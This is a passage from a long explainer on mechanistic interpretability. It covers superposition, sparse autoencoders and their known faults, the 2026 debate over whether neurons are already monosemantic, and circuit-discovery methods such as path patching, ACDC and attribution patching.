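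Anthropic staff produced all these numbers, using models whose weights only Anthropic holds. The team has released its code and prompts, and the blog post *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. Outsiders can therefore test the method on open models, but they can't repeat the Claude experiments.

The swaps were also less reliable on a broader set of tasks. The researchers exchanged one country, month, animal or number word for another and checked whether the model's answers to sixteen different questions changed accordingly. Only 76 of 192 attempts succeeded, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected, and swaps of number words failed most often. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for any number token.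 The J-lens can't distinguish these possibilities, because it measures only directions that correspond to words in the model's vocabulary.

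## Breaking activations into features

The Jacobian lens is limited to single tokens, and a probe is limited to one property chosen in advance. Some researchers want to split an activation into everything it represents, which first requires deciding what the pieces are. Neurons are the obvious candidates because the model already computes them separately and reading them requires no extra training.

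### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things that seem unrelated. In the best-known case, one neuron in an image classifier responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes this case for lay readers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from another image classifier, ResNet50. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. A researcher who sees such a neuron activate learns little about the image, and ablating it interferes with several things at once.

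A network could rotate its residual stream and still produce the same outputs, so none of the stream's coordinates is special, and there is no particular reason to expect concepts to line up with them. But in an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the result. Barez and colleagues call a set of coordinates like the MLP's neurons a privileged basis. Such a basis gives some reason to expect concepts to line up with individual neurons, though polysemantic neurons occur in MLPs too.

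The usual explanation has been superposition. If each neuron represented only one concept, a layer with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, and a language model probably needs far more. The model could fit them in by representing each concept as a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Each neuron would then help represent many concepts.

### Three features in two dimensions

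Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart in the plane:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each vector has length 1 (the second coordinates are ±√3/2, rounded), and the dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5. The layer stores the features by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction.

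If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the active feature interferes with the readings of the two inactive ones. A ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, changes the readings to 1, 0 and 0. This removes the interference, so the two neurons have stored three features without error.

This fails when features are active together. With features 1 and 2 both at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU removes the −1, leaving the right features at half strength. If all three features are active at strength 1, their directions cancel, so the activation is (0, 0) and every reading is 0.

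The scheme is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, that share is 57%.

Each direction in this example represents one feature, but both neurons respond to more than one. The first neuron's value rises with feature 1 and falls with the other two, and the second neuron's rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3. Real layers have many more dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 0.04 in size, although small interference from many active features can still add up.

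In 2025, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore presented evidence of overlapping vectors in real language models. They studied the output layers of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, as The Decoder reports in *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*. The models represented every token in the vocabulary with vectors that overlapped slightly, and the overlap shrank as the models got wider. Some overlap was unavoidable, because the vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens and the vectors have at most a few thousand dimensions. The more informative finding is that the models kept the rare tokens instead of dropping them to represent common ones cleanly. This evidence is about token vectors, so it doesn't show why MLP neurons are polysemantic.

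*Sparse Transformer* (2026) addresses that question more directly. The researchers trained a model in which few MLP neurons are active at a time, then trained an ordinary dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of its 8,192-neuron layers. The smaller layer reproduced the larger one's outputs with a normalised squared error of 0.078. This makes it plausible that a dense layer can approximate a much wider sparse one, though ordinary models may still have become polysemantic for other reasons.

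Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. Successful probing or steering can't establish those contributions either, because a concept can have its own direction whether or not that direction overlaps with others.

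### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover the feature directions from the activations alone. They run a trained model on a large amount of text, save the activations at one place in the network, and train the autoencoder to express each one as a sum of a few directions. Training the autoencoder doesn't change the model.

The encoder turns an activation h into a list z of feature strengths:

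z = ReLU(W_e (h − b) + b_e)

The decoder turns these back into an approximation of the activation:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here W_e is a table of weights, b and b_e are constant vectors, and d₁ to d_m are the directions, one for each feature. Training determines all of these. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and m is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in h.

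With so many directions, there are endless ways to reconstruct an activation exactly, and most of them use a meaningless mixture of features. The loss, which training minimises on average over all the saved activations, therefore has two parts:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The squared distance favors accurate reconstruction. The other term, called an L1 penalty, favors a small total strength, and λ sets the balance between them. Training must also keep the lengths of the directions fixed. Otherwise, it could halve every z and double every d, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

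The L1 penalty sets small strengths to zero but also shrinks large ones. Suppose a direction has true strength a, and no other direction overlaps with it. If the encoder gives it strength z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true strength of 0.1 becomes 0, as intended, but a true strength of 3 becomes 2.8.

Top-K autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest strengths for each activation. If K is 2 and the encoder's values are 5, 0.4, 3 and 0.2, the decoder receives 5, 0, 3 and 0. Every activation gets the same number of features, although some tokens presumably need more than others. BatchTopK therefore fixes the total number of features for a batch of activations instead of the number for each one, and JumpReLU learns thresholds and sets strengths below them to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders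 for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of these two methods on Google's Gemma-2-2B that gave mixed results.

An autoencoder can learn the correct dictionary and still compute the wrong feature strengths. Suppose it has learned the three directions from the example above and uses them in both its encoder and its decoder, with every constant at zero. It reconstructs the activation perfectly when one feature is active, but when two are active it computes half the correct strength for each and so returns half the activation.

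### Judging a dictionary

The average number of active features shows how sparse the descriptions are. Explained variance measures how accurate they are:

explained variance = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. If the squared error averages 20 and the activations' squared distance from their mean averages 100, the autoencoder explains 80% of the variance. The missing 20% may be noise, or it may include something the model needs.

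To test the reconstruction, researchers replace h with ĥ, let the remaining layers run and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. The model's loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the correct next token. If the loss rises from 3.0 to 3.2 with the reconstruction, the geometric mean of those probabilities falls by about 18%, because e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82.

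Researchers sometimes report the same result as a share of the loss recovered. If setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 8.0, the reconstruction recovers (8.0 − 3.2) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 96%. This percentage sounds more impressive than an increase of 0.2, mainly because zeroing the activation raises the loss so much.

These numbers don't show what a feature means, and a dictionary can have far too many features for people to label by hand, so a language model usually labels them. It receives passages on which a feature is highly active and writes a description, such as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge". A description that fits these passages may still be wrong. For example, the feature might respond to any bridge, but most strongly to famous ones.

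A better test is to have a model use the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues count this as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, they want the test to include near misses, such as passages about other bridges, and a check that the description doesn't fit similar features equally well. Researchers can also describe a feature by the words it makes the model more likely to produce, which may differ from the words that activate it.

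### Anthropic's studies of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) made sparse autoencoders popular. The team decomposed the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. Some responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Hebrew text. Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. But the model was tiny, and it was unclear whether the method would work on models that people used in practice.

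*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applied dictionary learning to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream at a middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. *i am the golden gate bridge*, a commentary on the study, adds that reconstruction improved steadily with more training compute, and that single neurons were again harder to interpret than features.

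The most famous feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. For 24 hours, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with this feature added to its activations. Lee (2024) recounts in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* that this version couldn't stop talking about the bridge. The team also found features associated with deception, bioweapons and racism. These were promising for safety, although a feature that responds to text about deception may not be involved when the model itself deceives someone.

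The method also works on image models. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained autoencoders on the early layers of the classifier that Olah and colleagues had studied neuron by neuron. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors for angles that no single neuron had seemed to cover, and split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to interpret.

### Known faults

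Some features never activate. These dead features waste capacity. A ReLU passes no gradient back to a feature whose strength is zero, so training cannot directly revive dead features. About 65% of the features in Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million were dead.

Another fault is splitting, in which a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. In the 2023 study, one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three, one of which responded mainly to the digits. The extra detail might be welcome, but splitting means that we can't tell how many features a model has by counting those in a dictionary.

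Absorption is more serious, because it makes a feature's label misleading. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for words beginning with S and another for the word "short". The activation for "short" should contain both, say as two perpendicular directions s and t, each with strength 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. If the autoencoder instead learns one direction for "short" that already includes the first letter, (s + t)/√2, it can reconstruct the same activation with a single strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. The penalty therefore favors leaving the S feature off for "short". A researcher who saw the S feature inactive might wrongly conclude that the model had no information about the first letter.

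Barez and colleagues also list instability across seeds, the random numbers from which training starts. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different seeds can learn different features, so probably neither dictionary simply lists the model's own units. Finding the same feature in both is reassuring, but its label could still be wrong.

How many features an autoencoder recovers also depends on its settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features, in which a Top-K autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when K was 20 but only 23.4% when K was 50. Researchers have no list of true features for a real language model, so they can't choose K by checking how many the autoencoder recovers.

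A further problem arises when researchers edit a feature. If they change its strength and put the new reconstruction into the model, they also remove everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and the output may change for that reason alone. They can avoid this by adding only the difference that the edit makes:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where D is the table of directions and z′ the edited list of strengths. If z′ equals z, this leaves the activation untouched, as it should.

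### Comparisons with simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of computing power to train, but on several tasks they have not beaten methods that need less. CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Gurgurov and colleagues, tests whether steering can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer relevantly in a chosen language. Steering with a difference of average activations scored 84.5, while the same approach using an autoencoder's features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two used different layers, so the autoencoder may not be responsible for the whole gap. Even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders at steering on AxBench, according to the benchmark's subtitle as listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features.

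How much autoencoder features help with classification depends on the baseline. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers built on these features outperformed those built on the last token's activation. But the last token is a weak baseline for a property that depends on the whole passage. When Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) let an ordinary probe take a learned weighted average over all the tokens, the autoencoder's apparent advantage shrank.

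Google DeepMind's interpretability team was also disappointed by its findings about probes on unfamiliar data, and in March 2025 it made breaking activations into features a lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, take this decision as a sign that the whole field is on the wrong track. That conclusion goes too far, since the team kept working on interpretability with different methods.

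Defenders of autoencoders answer that most of these comparisons begin with a known target, such as Spanish, for which a researcher can collect text and train a probe. A researcher who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has nothing to train a probe on, but can look through the features that are active when it misbehaves. Anthropic argued in 2024 that a team only has to train a dictionary once per model, and that searching it afterward takes little work. People still train autoencoders, and Neuronpedia lists dictionaries for recent open models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

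Other researchers still want to break activations into features, but with a unit other than single directions. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes one such method in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. It searches for small groups of dimensions. In an image model, for example, a rabbit takes up a few dimensions, with the ears in one region and the face in another. Balsam expects researchers to need several tools, each suited to a different part of the network.

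Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies in 2026 and concluded that much of the disagreement comes from treating different achievements as the same. An autoencoder may recover the true features of artificial data, produce features that people can describe, identify the features the model computes with, or improve performance on a task. Success at one doesn't imply success at another. For example, steering with a feature may work only because the edit activates a normally dormant pathway.

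They also show that evidence of usefulness can be fragile. In one study of how Gemma-2-2B classifies the sentiment of film reviews, an intervention improved the model's score by 37 points with one wording of the prompt and by 3 points with another. They advise starting with a well-tuned probe to detect a known property, and trying a simple steering direction before an autoencoder to control an output. They consider autoencoders worth considering when people can use the same detailed set of features to explore many questions. This advice seems fair given the evidence, but it gives autoencoders a much smaller role than researchers had in mind in 2024, when they hoped to find the basic units of a model's computation.

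### The case for going back to neurons

Some researchers now doubt that they needed to look beyond neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. If they are right, one of the main arguments for training a dictionary on MLP activations is weaker than it seemed.

Nick Cammarata made a bolder claim on 15 October 2026 in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", an essay for Goodfire. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which helped make the cat and car neuron famous, and he now thinks that he and others misread the neuron. After seeing its images hundreds of times, he spent a few seconds asking what they might have in common and concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes the essay at length.

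If this reading is right, the neuron should respond to pointed things that are neither cats nor cars, but not to rounded animals. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it responds to fox faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this general type, each detecting a pose or outline shared by objects of different kinds.

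Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one concept and comes to detect related ones during training. For instance, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron combined two unrelated things. Another neuron responded to "pr", to some strings of base64 and to some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the base64, he found words containing "pr".

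Recursive generalization and superposition make opposite predictions about which concepts share a neuron. Under superposition, unrelated concepts can share a neuron because they rarely occur together. If Cammarata is right about recursive generalization, concepts share a neuron because the network treats them as similar. He doesn't claim that this explains every polysemantic neuron. Poor tools, poor descriptions and flaws in a network's training could also make a neuron look polysemantic.

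Gorton's results don't show which explanation is right. If an autoencoder splits a V-shape neuron into one feature for cat faces and another for car fronts, the network may have packed two concepts together, or the autoencoder may have divided one general concept into special cases.

From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. A pole is presumably the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so one neuron could have a separate job for each. He reports similar results for language models with up to trillions of parameters.

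For the older GPT-2 XL, he judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, with a margin of sampling error of about 4 points either way. This figure is not directly comparable with the one from 2023, when his project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons, because the two measure different things.

In the 2023 project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and then used it to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a text. The 1.7% are the neurons whose activity it predicted accurately enough to pass a threshold. The 70% are neurons for which Cammarata, working with newer AI tools, could identify one main meaning. A neuron could easily have a clear main meaning and still fail the 2023 test, for example if it also responded weakly to many other things. Both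 the tools and the standard have changed, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the increase comes from each. Thezvi, who is broadly impressed by the essay, also warns against comparing the two figures directly.

### Objections to the essay

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. This objection is strong because an imaginative person or a language model can find a connection between almost any two things, and allowing for "related offshoots" makes this easier. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative.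 That description might be exactly right, but only a test on new examples and near misses could show it. The dobermann and the snail are tests of this kind, and the 90% estimate would be more convincing if every neuron in the audit had passed a similar test.

Nanda also worries that someone may understand part of what a neuron does and miss the rest, and that neurons can have effects in combination that none has alone. The Hindustan Times report gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata replies in effect that as researchers explain more neurons, each remaining one has fewer possible explanations, so understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding a chosen part.

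*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that work together on a computation, such as copying or arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons within one layer passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency. So small groups explain some behaviour, but they are far from a complete account. The other prompts may still be explainable, since the necessary neurons may be spread over several layers or belong to larger groups.

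Even if every MLP neuron had exactly one meaning, there would still be superposition in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons writing to a residual stream of only 1,600 dimensions, so the directions they write in have to overlap. Cammarata's argument could therefore be right about MLP neurons, but researchers would still need another way to read the residual stream, where Anthropic trained its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

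Some commentators were much more excited than Nanda, and an anonymous OpenAI employee suggested people may remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is hopeful too, but warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about his discovery and wrong about what it means. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. He has promised a technical companion paper on the language models, but it had not appeared when IBTimes UK covered the dispute. Outsiders will need it to check how he chose the neurons, what he counted as one main job, and how much of each neuron's activity that job explains.

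## Finding circuits

Once researchers know which features or neurons are active on a prompt, they look for circuits to learn how these combine to produce the output. Wang and colleagues treat the whole model as a graph. Each node is a piece of the computation, such as an attention head, and each edge carries one node's output to another node that uses it. A circuit is a subgraph (some of the nodes and edges) that is responsible for a particular behaviour.

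The researcher decides what counts as a node. If the nodes are whole heads and MLPs, GPT-2 small has 156, plus the input and the output. The graph gets much larger if every neuron is a node, or if each head counts separately at each token position. Olah and colleagues used features as nodes in their original circuits. A coarse graph is quicker to search, but a head can have unrelated functions on different inputs, so a description of its role may be correct only for the prompts in the study.

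Edges can skip layers, because a head in layer 2 adds its output to the residual stream, where a head in layer 9 can read it directly. The layer-2 head may also affect the layer-9 head indirectly, by changing what a head in layer 5 writes. Much of the work of finding a circuit is separating direct effects from indirect ones.

### Induction heads

The best-known simple circuit has two attention heads and completes repeated sequences. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A occurs again later, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict B next. For example, after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it raises the score of "ley".

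To see how this works, we need a little more detail about attention. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at the current and every earlier position. It gives the most weight to positions whose keys best match the query. It then copies information, called the value, from those positions. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers use this to complete A B … A:

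1. At B, a previous-token head attends one position back and adds information about A to the residual stream. The stream at B now records both the current token and the one before it.
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches keys containing "the previous token was A". The key at B does, so the head attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B to the residual stream at the second A, which raises B's logit.

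The induction head can't do this until the previous-token head has written its information, so the circuit needs at least two layers. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones. The rule works for any A and B, so the heads don't just reproduce common word pairs.

Tracing the weights is much harder in large models, so the team defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens suit this test because nothing the model learned about ordinary text helps to predict them. But a head could pass the test without using the two-head mechanism.

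Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads cause most in-context learning, which they measured as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They studied 34 transformers during training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed at the same point in training as a sudden improvement in in-context learning. Ablation gives strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but the team acknowledges that the evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

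*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides causal evidence for somewhat larger models on an artificial prediction task. Ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating equal numbers of other heads had little or no effect. The evidence is convincing for that task, but one would most expect induction heads to matter in a task built from repeating token patterns.

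### The Mary and John circuit

Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification is still the standard example of a full circuit study. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* explains that the task is appealing partly because the right answer is a single token and researchers can vary the names, places, objects and sentence structure separately. Wang and colleagues drew from 100 first names and 20 common words each for places and objects, all one token long, and put the right name first in some sentences and second in others. They measured the logit difference.

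A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. The researchers wanted to know whether GPT-2 small does something like this and, if so, which heads it uses.

Ordinary activation patching can't answer this by itself, because replacing a head's output also changes every later head that uses it. The team therefore developed path patching, which measures the effect of a sender head on a chosen receiver, such as another head's query or the final logits. It compares the original prompt with one that has the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name repeats:

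1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Return to the original prompt. Replace the sender's output with its value from the other prompt, and hold every other head at its original value.
3. Run the model with these values, letting the MLPs respond to the change.
4. Save the value the receiver would have had in this run.
5. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver with the saved value, and measure the logit difference.

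Holding the other heads fixed blocks indirect routes through them. If the logit difference drops sharply, the connection from sender to receiver matters.

The researchers started from the logits and worked backwards. At the last position, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 made the largest direct contributions to the right answer (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero). On average, these name mover heads gave 59% of their attention to the right name. To check that the heads copy names in general, they took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP and multiplied it by a head's copying weights. The name was then among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

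Next they searched for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found four. These S-inhibition heads (S is the subject, here John) make the name movers attend less to "John". They could do this by passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. The team separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences with the names changed, the positions swapped, or both. Let t be 1 if the information about the name is correct, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it points to the wrong name, and let p be 1 or −1 for correct or reversed information about position. The results roughly fit

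logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Position matters more than the name itself. When only the position was reversed, the predicted value was −1.32 and the measured value was −0.99. When both position and name were reversed, the predicted value was −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model then preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

Another step back led to the heads that detect the repetition, and completed the circuit of 26 heads:

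| Class of head | Number | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Pass the signal to the last position, where it turns the name movers away from "John" |
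| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

Two of these classes were surprising. Induction heads normally help predict the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, which here would be "went". In this circuit, later heads instead use their output to locate the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not work out how. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. The team speculates that these heads stop the model from being too confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

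### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. For any set of components, let F be the average logit difference after mean-ablating the rest of the model.

A circuit is faithful if it performs like the full model on its own, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, and people often report this as the circuit achieving 87% of the model's performance.

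A faithful circuit can still miss much of the mechanism. If a model has two copies of a circuit and either is enough, one copy alone will be perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after the same damage. For every set K of nodes in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If K is the whole of the copy that researchers found, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still does the task with the other copy.

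Checking every K is impractical, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. The team found only small differences for random sets and whole classes of heads. But when they built sets one node at a time to maximize the difference, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the completeness test badly for some sets. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

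Minimality asks whether the circuit contains nodes it doesn't need. For each node v, there should be a set K whose removal makes v important, so that

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. Every node changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This is a lenient standard, because 1% is small and the researchers could choose K separately for each node. They needed some freedom, however, because a backup head only matters once the name movers are gone. Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by just 5%.

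A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. The simpler circuit left out the backup and negative heads, and its gap from the full model was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. But it failed the completeness test even on random sets, where the larger circuit did well. Both did about equally badly on the sets built to be difficult. A further problem is whether a different circuit could pass the same tests.

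Wang and colleagues also tested the prediction that repeating both names should cause more errors. They put a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the part that introduces the two people and the part where John gives something away. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%, so the extra length wasn't the cause. The prediction was right, but the researchers admit that someone could have guessed this weakness without knowing the circuit. The model still ranked the right name higher on most prompts, and the circuit doesn't fully explain how.

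Much else remains unexplained. The model can still do the task when almost any single MLP is removed, but it fails when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed together. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, the team again found a few heads that directly affect the output, but some of these did not attend to the two names.

### Removing edges automatically

Path patching by hand is slow, even in a small model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that circuit studies usually follow the same steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, then divide the model into nodes, and finally patch repeatedly to remove whatever isn't needed for the behaviour. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the patching.

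ACDC starts with the full graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node, it tries removing each incoming edge by replacing the activation that the edge carries with one from a corrupted prompt. It then measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the remaining graph's predictions and the full model's, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If removing the edge increases the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes it permanently. For example, if τ is 0.05 and the divergence is 0.10, ACDC removes an edge whose removal raises the divergence to 0.12. If removing the next edge would raise it to 0.30, ACDC keeps that edge.

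Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on known circuits. One of these circuits lets GPT-2 small continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five component types in the circuit.

ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. On two tiny models built to run a known algorithm, it recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but poorly when it used corrupted prompts. In one experiment, even the order in which it tried the edges changed the outcome. ACDC also tends to miss components that make the model's performance worse. On the Mary and John task, it could not recover the negative name movers when optimising the logit difference, and found them with KL divergence only when τ was very small.

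It is also hard to score an algorithm against a circuit that people found by hand. The human version of the Mary and John circuit has 1,041 edges in this graph, and probably includes some that don't matter and leaves out some that do. The algorithm may therefore be marked wrong for finding an edge that matters but that people missed.

### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge, which quickly becomes impractical for larger models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If e is the activation an edge carries and L is the metric, the estimated effect of corrupting the edge is

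(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

where the gradient comes from the clean run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply this to every edge and keep the ones with the largest estimates, ignoring the sign. The method, called edge attribution patching, needs one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients, however many edges there are.

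Attribution patching saves compute by assuming that the metric changes linearly. Suppose the metric L equals 3x when x is below 1 and stays at 3 when x is above 1. If x is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers L from 3 to 0. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways the approximation can miss important components, and proposed a corrected version for large models.

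When Syed and colleagues checked the estimates against real patching on a small model, the correlation was surprisingly weak (R² of 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. KL divergence also can't be used as the metric, because it is at its minimum on the clean run, where every gradient is zero. Yet edge attribution patching matched the human circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, perhaps because an approximate ranking is enough to separate important edges from the rest. The researchers suggest using it to discard most edges, then running ACDC on those that remain.

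Agreement with a circuit found by humans can be misleading, though. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) took the smallest circuit from edge attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the human-found Mary and John circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, while the equivalent circuit for the task about years reached 51%. Missing a single crucial edge can greatly reduce the faithfulness of a circuit that otherwise looks right. On a grammar task, the likely cause was a missing edge from the input to the first MLP.

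A more accurate version averages the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted activations. In the example with x, the slope is 0 for half of the path and 3 for the other half, so the average is 1.5 and the estimate is −2 × 1.5 = −3, which is correct. This takes more runs, but far fewer than one per edge. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies the same task in a state-space model, notes that the main drawback of all these methods is that they find nodes but don't show what the nodes do.

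### Transcoders and replacement models

Features may be easier to explain than heads, because each is supposed to represent one thing. But sparse autoencoders are awkward for tracing circuits. They describe an activation at one place, and a feature's effect on later features passes through the MLPs, where many neurons apply a nonlinear function.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to get around this. A transcoder is trained to take an MLP's input and predict its output using only a few active features, so it can stand in for the MLP. The Anthropic team used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If a_k is the list of feature strengths at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

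ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) a₁ + W_(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

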